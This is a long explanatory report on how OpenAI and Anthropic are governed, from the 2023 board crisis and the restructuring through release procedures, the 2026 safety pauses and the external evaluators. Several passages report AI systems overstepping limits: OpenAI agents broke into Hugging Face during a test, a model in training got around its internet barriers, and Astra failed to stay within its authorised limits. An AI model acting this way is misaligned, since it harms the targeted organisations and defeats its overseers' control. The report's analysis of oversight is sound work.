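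Microsoft accepted these terms and committed about $13 billion. Investors probably saw the warning about donations as a legal precaution, since the board had never used its powers against them.

### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board had six members that autumn. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

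On Friday, 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors said publicly that Altman's lack of candour had hindered the board's work, but gave no example. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

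Investors spent Saturday pressing for Altman's return. They could not vote on board members, so they had to apply pressure through Microsoft, the staff and the press. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had not dismissed Altman over wrongdoing or over the company's financial, business, safety or security practices.

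Altman came back to the office on Sunday to negotiate. His side wanted the directors to resign, and the talks failed. Late that night the board appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

Hours later, on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Reuters reported that some investors were considering suing the directors, although the board would have been unusually difficult to sue because it had no duty to maximise investors' profits.

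On Tuesday night the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman did not get his board seat back at first, and he accepted an investigation into what had happened. The share sale went ahead a few weeks later.

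### Legal power and practical power

Legally, four of six votes were enough to dismiss Altman, and no shareholder could overrule the directors or vote them out.

In practice, the nonprofit's directors controlled a company that could lose its most valuable assets to Microsoft. Microsoft owned the data centres where OpenAI trained its models, and it had a licence to the existing technology. If the staff moved too, Microsoft could rebuild most of OpenAI without the nonprofit's consent. Nadella's offer to hire the employees made their threat to leave credible because they could continue their careers at Microsoft.

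According to the employees' letter, directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors may well have been right under charity law, since a nonprofit that exists to make AGI safe does not have to keep a business alive. But the collapse would probably not have advanced the board's mission, because the researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation with no nonprofit above it.

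The directors also needlessly weakened their own position. They had no permanent successor ready, gave Microsoft almost no warning and never told employees what Altman had done. The episode is therefore stronger evidence about boards that refuse to explain themselves than about boards in general that confront a popular chief executive.

### Was safety the cause?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI never released the full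 report, and it announced Altman's return to the board along with the summary.

Shear had given a similar account on his first day, when he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Reuters, however, reported that week that researchers had warned the directors in a letter about a potentially dangerous advance. WilmerHale's findings do not support that story.

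In May 2024, Toner told a podcast that Altman had for years withheld information from the board or misrepresented it. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Taylor, who by then chaired the board, replied that the review had rejected safety as the reason for Altman's removal.

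These accounts conflict less than they seem to. WilmerHale addressed whether the directors were worried about a particular product or the speed of development. Toner said the directors could no longer rely on what Altman told them, including about safety. Directors who depend on the chief executive for information can't supervise safety once they stop believing him. Nobody has shown that the directors and Altman disagreed about whether to hold back a particular model.

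The question of trust came up again in court in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk's lawyers used testimony from former insiders connected with the dismissal to portray Altman as untrustworthy (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Fight Nears an Ego-Driven End*, 2026), but the case ended on a different issue.

### The attempt to end nonprofit control

Altman's removal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors had watched a charity's board nearly destroy their investment, which gave them a reason to want an ordinary company. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024, they made restructuring a condition. The Fletcher School at Tufts University explains that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional business whose investors could own shares without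 profit caps. SoftBank added its own condition the following spring.

OpenAI published its plan in December 2024. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff to fund work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more control over the company than any other minority shareholder. Press reports valued its proposed stake at about $30 billion, which was 19% of OpenAI's latest valuation of $157 billion, or 9% of the $340 billion valuation at which the company was then trying to raise money.

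An ordinary company could have carried out this recapitalization with its shareholders' consent, but a charity can't give away its assets so easily. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered there, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She opened a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to examine the terms. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, ran his own investigation.

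Nonprofits, labour leaders and former employees petitioned both officials in April 2025. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. But ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

Within a week, Not For Private Gain objected that under the new plan, directors of the proposed corporation would have no primary duty to the mission unless its charter specifically gave them one. Otherwise, they would only have to balance the mission against profit, as directors of any Delaware benefit corporation do.

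The attorneys general pressed OpenAI on this for several months. In a letter quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, they told the company that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this requirement. On 28 October 2025, both let the restructuring go ahead after OpenAI accepted about twenty conditions. The table is based on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three designs.

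| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the company's directors and can veto safety decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | On everything | No | On safety and security only |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | No special role for the nonprofit | No special role beyond its safety and board powers |
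| Profit caps | Yes | Not mentioned | No |

The nonprofit, which became the OpenAI Foundation, therefore ended up in a far stronger position than under the first plan, but a weaker one than under the original design. It lost the most control over issues other than safety where commercial and public interests might conflict, such as lobbying or what to do with AGI once it exists.

### Who owns OpenAI

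OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the holdings when the deal closed. The figures for 2023 come from press reports at the time.

| Holder | November 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 49% | About 27% |
| Other investors, and current and former employees | About 49% | 47% |

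The nonprofit's old and new percentages measure different things, so the thirteenfold increase does not show how the value of its share changed. If OpenAI had become as profitable as its founders hoped, nearly all the money would eventually have exceeded the caps and gone to the nonprofit. The foundation now gets 26% from the first dollar but has lost its claim on the rest. OpenAI has never published enough about the caps for outsiders to calculate which arrangement is worth more.

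The foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). In May, CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* put the company's value at $852 billion. These rough figures imply a stake of about 23%, which suggests that new investors have diluted the foundation a little. No comparable update for Microsoft is public.

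The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. It pays out if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, when the shares that existed at closing would be worth over $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed when the public needs caution. The concern is fair, but the foundation already owns $200 billion of stock, so the warrant probably adds little to its incentive. A three-month delay would also affect the share price after 15 years much less than a disaster would.

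### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October, sets out the terms most fully. Delaware's terms are nearly the same.

The foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, through a special class of stock called Class N. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not call that power "sole". The company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* nevertheless described both of the foundation's powers as exclusive.

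With the October 2025 holdings and one vote per share, shareholders would find this very difficult. The foundation's 26% leaves 74% in other hands, so the holders of about nine in ten of those shares would have to agree:

66.7% ÷ 74% ≈ 90%.

Investors could not remove directors without Microsoft's support, because shareholders other than Microsoft and the foundation together hold only 47%. Even if they succeeded, the foundation would choose the replacements. Investors could still use the threat of removal to pressure an outspoken director, but they could not take over the board.

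Under OpenAI's charter, the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware law lets a company's charter change its board's usual powers in this way. Anthropic's directors can weigh investors' returns in such decisions without breaking their own charter.

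The rule excludes one reason for releasing a model, but directors could still approve the release for another. A director who wants to launch quickly could argue, for example, that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals, or that a launch date is a commercial matter to which the rule does not apply. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain noted in 2026, so outsiders can't tell how often the rule applies.

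The strongest provision concerns the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models and can require changes, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee what the memorandum calls an effective approval right over the company's actions on safety. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

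The committee can therefore act directly. If its members learned that a model due out that week could help attackers shut down a power grid, they could forbid its release without replacing any directors.

Other terms are meant to stop OpenAI from quietly undoing these arrangements. The company can't change its mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new voting stock without the foundation's written approval. The foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. It must also tell the office in advance about material changes to the committee's authority. Senior company executives must be available to meet Bonta's staff every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

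Notice gives an attorney general time to object but no veto. The foundation keeps control only as long as it holds the Class N stock, and under the memorandum, the foundation's own board decides whether to give that stock up. An attorney general who thought the directors were betraying the charity would have to persuade a judge, though the public has even less recourse at Anthropic.

The company must publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. In it, OpenAI commits to stop competing with a careful project that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping it. But this commitment is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain doubts that it is legally binding.

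### The committee in practice

Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays to models. It had also held up others by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not resisted.

This is better evidence than exists for Anthropic's trust, because it shows a nonprofit body slowing releases. Its value depends on details Kolter did not give. His description would fit a two-day delay to finish paperwork or a two-month delay to a major model. The lack of resistance could mean either that management respects the committee or that the committee never asked for anything that would cost the company much money.

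The committee also has little help. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign in September 2026 that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation had no chief executive either. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can veto releases, though he was answering a question about safety research and may not have meant to play down the committee.

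During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Staff had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier. OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone told the committee at the time. The committee's veto over releases is of limited use when a model causes harm before release. Its authority to review development would cover such tests if its members heard about them.

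The committee has since gained a member with the technical knowledge that Anthropic's trustees lack. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reported that Paul Christiano was joining the foundation's board and the committee. Christiano helped develop a standard method of training language models while at OpenAI, and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. On joining, he wrote publicly that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He therefore seems unlikely to approve whatever management sends him.

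### The same people on two boards

OpenAI's structure page lists eight foundation directors: Taylor, D'Angelo, Kolter, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also sit on the company's board. In July 2026 two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

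Most of the foundation's directors would therefore be judging their own conduct if they had to decide whether to remove the company's board for neglecting the mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, wrote that the foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

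Outside business ties add to the concern. Vélez and Vince both run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers. Customers usually want better models soon, though a bank also has good reason to fear a model that helps hackers.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and this argument has some merit. The directors of 2023 knew too little about the company, and people who attend its board meetings hear about problems sooner. Kolter's later testimony about delays also weakens Weissman's claim. But Kolter is the one director whom the attorneys general barred from the company's board, so his committee's record also supports having more directors who are not on that board.

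Both states required a second foundation-only director by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. Christiano could fill this role if he stays off the company's board, and the report of his appointment mentions only the foundation's board. He would then clearly satisfy Delaware's condition, which requires two such directors. California's condition requires "at least one current" foundation director besides Kolter, which might mean someone who was already on the foundation's board in 2025.

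Two directors out of about ten could not outvote the rest. The memorandum's terms also protect the committee's authority better than they protect its members. OpenAI must notify California before it changes what the committee can do, but the memorandum does not require notice if the foundation's board replaces a member who causes difficulty with a more agreeable one.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and the company of having "stolen a charity" by moving its work into a for-profit business, with Microsoft's help. He asked the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI pay its nonprofit more than $130 billion, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

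A win for Musk would have given a donor the result the board failed to achieve in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no condition to his gifts, had once wanted a for-profit company himself, and had sued only after founding a competitor. The law professors Daniel Hemel and John Coates testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit business, which had made the nonprofit far richer.

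After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury deliberated for about 90 minutes on 18 May 2026 and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that Musk's claims were timely only if the harm had occurred after cutoff dates between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim.

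The jury found that the claims were filed too late, so, as the verdict form required, it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. OpenAI can fairly say it won, but no court has approved its move from charity to business.

Musk promised to appeal. Part of his case is still open, including claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, so to appeal the part he had lost he needed the judge to issue a separate final judgment on it. He asked for one on 19 May. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary that follows the case into August, reports that she had not granted it and that he had not filed an appeal. The appeal by Musk's side against OpenAI that some news reports mention concerns a separate lawsuit, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. In July the judge appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, for the remaining claims, according to MLex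 (2026).

The state attorneys general are still the main people who can hold OpenAI to its mission. A private donor has to show that he sued in time and that his own gift gives him the right to sue. The state officials can enforce signed terms, meet regularly with the company, and have no competing AI business.

### Authority without shares

Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. At the time, the company's website mentioned only a small indirect interest, through a fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. OpenAI's October 2025 breakdown of its ownership lists no separate stake for him, though any shares he received would be part of the 47% that employees and other investors hold. Altman has no special voting rights, which only the foundation holds.

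Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, but he still has a financial interest in its business because he has invested in companies that deal with it, including Reddit, which licenses content to OpenAI. He gains much less directly from a quick release than Anthropic's founders do.

Formally, Altman has one vote on each board. His job became somewhat safer in October 2025, when new bylaws took effect. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), summarising evidence from Musk's expert witness David Schizer, reports that dismissing the chief executive now takes two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. With eight such directors after the July appointments, six would have to agree to dismiss him, so any three could block it.

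This rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023. All three outside directors voted to dismiss him, and under the new rule Sutskever's vote would not have counted or been needed. The foundation could also get around the rule, because it can replace the company's directors at any time with others willing to dismiss him. This is unlikely because the boards overlap, so directors would have to remove themselves or their close colleagues.

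Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023 because hundreds of people decided to support him at once, each for reasons that could change, such as a share sale, a job offer from Microsoft, or belief in his leadership. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, could use his votes at Meta to return after a dismissal even if every employee and every other investor wanted him gone.

Altman's authority is therefore easier to lose than Zuckerberg's, because a scandal or a bad year could turn staff and investors against him but would not affect Zuckerberg's votes. Altman also depends more on what these supporters want. Zuckerberg could hold back a profitable model for a year over everyone's objections, but if Altman did so, he might lose the investors and employees who protected him from his board. But the same people might take his side again if he wanted to release a model that the safety committee had forbidden.

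The committee would be in a better position than the directors of 2023. It could explain its decision with test results, and the foundation would have to answer to state officials if it gave way. Employees might also find it harder to leave together, because OpenAI is much larger than it was in 2023 and another company would have to hire thousands of them. But the committee's contractual power to stop a release does not help it keep the researchers, and no dispute has yet shown whether enough of them would stay.

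## Who inside the company can hold back a model

Employees have to test a model, and somebody has to judge whether the results are good enough, before OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees can object to its release. At OpenAI the chief executive makes that judgement, and at Anthropic the chief executive makes it with one colleague. Both companies delayed models in 2026, although they lost time to competitors by doing so.

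### Anthropic: two people decide

Anthropic sets out its procedure in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, the company's specialists test what its models can do, for instance whether they could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and then draft a Risk Report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.

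The report goes to Amodei and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the policy. These two normally "make the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that follow from it. They tell the board and the trust afterwards. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between Amodei and the officer. But the officer's duties include approving individual release decisions, so if the officer refused, Amodei would have to appoint a replacement or openly depart from the policy.

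The trustees have a veto in only one case. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a dangerous model largely because competitors' models already pose much the same danger, an argument it calls marginal risk analysis, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. The trustees could use this veto without replacing any directors. But it rests on a voluntary policy, which the board can change after consulting the trustees, even if they disagree.

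The veto may also come too late. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with every release, so a model can reach customers before a report covers it. The company has to publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the rule about approval by the board and the trust mentions only Risk Reports.

The July policy doesn't mention the board's two-member safety and risk committee. It entitles the board to quarterly updates on employees' reports of possible violations, and to prompt notice of any confirmed violation that creates a material safety risk. The committee could still be useful because two directors can study this information more closely than a full board can. But they can't order a delay unless two more directors join them, and Anthropic is not known to have given the committee its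 own power to stop a release.

Anthropic publishes a redacted version of each Risk Report and must disclose where it made cuts. At least 200 employees, about 4% of the staff, receive the full text, so management would find it hard to hide an alarming result from everyone who could recognise it. Staff can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

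Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or that has dramatically sped up AI progress. Since April 2026, however, the trustees have been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report and have had to approve the reviewers, according to the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). This partly makes up for the trustees' lack of technical knowledge, because they no longer have to rely on the staff's interpretation of test results.

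### OpenAI: advice, decision and veto

OpenAI's procedure separates advice from decision more clearly. Under version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), staff run automated tests on each new frontier model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The group judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of danger in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

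The group then reviews the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger protections. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. He appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. OpenAI states that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A chief executive could therefore release a model against its advice without breaking any rule, though OpenAI documents the group's reasoning and employees can ask for a summary.

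Altman faces a stronger check from above than Amodei, because the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release and the framework allows the board to reverse his decisions. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI wrote that the advisory group "may" review these decisions and that the committee may oversee them, so outsiders can't tell how many either body sees.

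It is also unclear how well OpenAI staffs the testing. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI promises that when it releases a major model, it will publish the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for going ahead, redacting where necessary. California law also requires the company to document how it manages catastrophic risks, which OpenAI does in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

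OpenAI had said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. But when it announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, it already suspected that its model Astra had become the first to do so. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The release didn't necessarily break the framework, because OpenAI had added safeguards and limited access to the model's full hacking abilities, but the company was still revising its rules for such models when it had to apply them.

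### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, if a model turned out to need stronger protections than the company had ready, the company had to reduce the risk promptly to an acceptable level until those protections were in place, regardless of what competitors did.

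Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, ended this unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It still promises to maintain, on its own, protections against users who want help with biological weapons. It also publishes safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but says they aren't "hard commitments".

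Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, though this promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, and its own are worse. If Anthropic and a careless rival were both a month away from a model that could replace their researchers, the old policy would have required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards first,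 but the new one doesn't require it to wait.

Amodei himself says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The promise to use a lead for safety will therefore seldom apply, and it is least likely to apply in a close race, when Anthropic is most tempted to cut corners. Critics had a similar complaint about the October prospectus. The newsletter thezvi concluded from it that Anthropic would not slow down alone and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

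Readers of version 3.0 also found it unclear whether Anthropic could still pause when the policy didn't require it. In April the company confirmed that it could, and it has since added that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer can therefore still choose to pause, but they no longer have a rule to cite when others press them.

OpenAI included a similar exception earlier, in the April 2025 framework. OpenAI can lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. But it has to confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's exception is broader because it can let the company continue before a competitor releases anything.

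### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped work for safety reasons in the second half of 2026. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. Anthropic's November delay affected pretraining, the initial stage.

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare models for release | Two weeks |
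| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| October | OpenAI | The planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date known |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January |

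OpenAI's August pauses followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and the first warnings about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some Astra and cybersecurity research also stayed on hold until it could meet tougher security standards. The company's new monitoring increased its computing needs by about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), and that increase will last much longer than a two-week pause.

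Anthropic announced its own August pause in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to get around the barriers between it and the internet. The company halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days, according to OpenAI's November account, and has since built a control that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an order. A week later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI later confirmed it was holding the model back to meet its safety standards.

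OpenAI has not said who made these decisions. Under its framework, Altman or someone he designated would make them, but the foundation's committee had formally asked for delays before and may have done so again. OpenAI's announcements would look the same either way, so the pauses don't show whether the committee is powerful or management simply agreed with it.

At Anthropic, Amodei announced the November delay himself. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend), and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was too slow. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. Anthropic has not said whether the board or the trust took part in the decision.

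Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, said that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. If so, the pause would affect sales much sooner than late pretraining would. The commentary also described a new rule barring a newly trained frontier model from helping to develop its successors for 14 days, except in safety work.

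These delays gave competitors time. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. OpenAI said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Altman and Greg Brockman complained that the company had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Neither of the companies that delayed has published an estimate of the revenue it lost.

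No investor is known to have objected to any of the pauses. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay, eleven days after the listing, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors can't have been very alarmed, but the rise doesn't prove that they approve of slowing down, since other news may have moved the price. A delay in pretraining also costs nothing in the current quarter, and Anthropic can use some of the idle chips to serve customers. Private complaints from large investors would not show up in the share price.

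Most of the pauses also followed security incidents, so even an investor who cared only about profit might have wanted a halt. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it and the policy did not require it. It counts against thezvi's prediction that the company would not slow down alone, although six weeks is a short test. Amodei announced the delay in an essay where he asked Congress to slow every developer, so he also had a political reason to show that Anthropic would go first.

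### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders usually learn about a model from documents its developer chose to publish. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic let the research nonprofit METR review internal data and interview staff. METR reported in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI itself accounted for much of the speedup. This was an awkward finding for a company that wants the industry to slow down, so it is a good sign that METR could publish it. But METR was estimating how fast Anthropic was moving, not checking whether a particular model was ready for release.

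OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out their terms:

- Apollo Research will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It had proposed a broader survey.
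- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that only employees use.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

This access is much narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. An engineer who wanted to warn the evaluators about a rushed release would have to do so with the company's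 knowledge.

OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. The publication terms are also better than the critics' summary suggests. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can say so publicly.

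None of the evaluators at either company can stop a release. They can warn the chief executive, and their reports can give directors or state officials a reason to act. The reports will help most if they arrive before a launch, and most of OpenAI's first assessments will continue into 2027.

### The White House accord

The embedded evaluators also count towards the commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

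OpenAI said its four agreements "support" its commitments under the accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. But according to thezvi, none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which an auditor would normally do. Anthropic's policy already provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures, though not of whether its decisions were sound.

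By early December, METR had published one review of Anthropic, and OpenAI's evaluators had started work or were about to. None of the six signatories is publicly known to have completed an audit under the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI both have board safety committees, but OpenAI's existed long before the accord, and Anthropic has not said the accord was the reason for its own.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may find out more than the evaluators. In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. OpenAI has not yet answered these claims at trial. If the case goes ahead, Bonta can ask a judge to make OpenAI hand over its internal messages, including any in which employees or the safety committee asked the company to hold back a model.

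## What securities law does to a chief executive's warnings

People deciding whether to buy a company's shares also read its chief executive's warnings that AI could be catastrophic. American securities law lets investors sue over statements that misled them, so they might one day want the same internal messages as Bonta. The rules change as a company moves from planning a share sale to being listed.

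### Publicity before a share sale

Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933 bars a company from offering shares to the public before it has filed a registration statement. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to cover publicity that stirs up interest in the shares, even if it doesn't mention a sale. After filing, executives can pitch the shares in person, but most written offers must be a prospectus or follow special rules. Lawyers call the time under these restrictions the quiet period. The restrictions are meant to make investors base their decisions on a document that includes the risks rather than on flattering press coverage.

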